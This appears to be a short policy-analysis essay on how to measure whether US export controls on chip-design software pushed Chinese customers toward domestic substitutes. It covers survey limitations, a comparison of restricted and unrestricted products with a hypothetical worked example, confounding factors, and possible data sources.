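Surveys of American companies help little with this question. In the US-China Business Council's 2025 survey, about 40% of members reported harm from American export controls, including lost sales and a reputation as unreliable suppliers. Such answers can show that companies lost customers, but not whether the Chinese replacements work well or whether the customers would have left anyway. The council's members also come from many industries, and companies that have already left China are less likely to be members.

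Comparing restricted products with similar unrestricted ones would tell more. If Chinese policy had the same effect on both, then roughly

effect of controls = change in Chinese share of restricted products − change in Chinese share of unrestricted products.

Suppose Chinese suppliers gained 15 percentage points of the market in restricted tools and 10 points in tools for designing ordinary circuit boards, which stayed freely available. Chinese policy and general improvement would then account for about 10 of the 15 points, and the controls for the other 5.

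The assumption is weak because Chinese officials probably give the most money to the products they expect Washington to restrict, so the comparison would overstate how much the controls did to create rivals. The comparison could also understate this effect, because a ban on one tool may frighten customers into replacing their other American tools, and it would count those replacements as part of the normal trend. Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing years in which Chinese funding stayed about the same, and the second by comparing designers on the Entity List with similar companies that aren't.

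Some of the data needed to judge the ban's effect already exists. The ESD Alliance collects quarterly sales from design-software companies by product type and region, but its regional totals combine China with most of Asia. Synopsys and Cadence know which Chinese customers renewed their contracts after July 2025, for which tools and for how long. If most renewed the same tools on the same terms, the ban did little lasting damage. If they renewed only the tools that no Chinese company makes, the ban probably sped up the search for substitutes.

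Sales figures don't measure how much a restriction slows Chinese designers in the meantime. To measure that, an engineer would have to run the same RTL through Chinese and American tools, then compare the size, speed and power use of the resulting chips and the months of work each took. Huawei has very probably done this already, since it has a Chinese tool chain, old licences for American tools and many designs to test them on.
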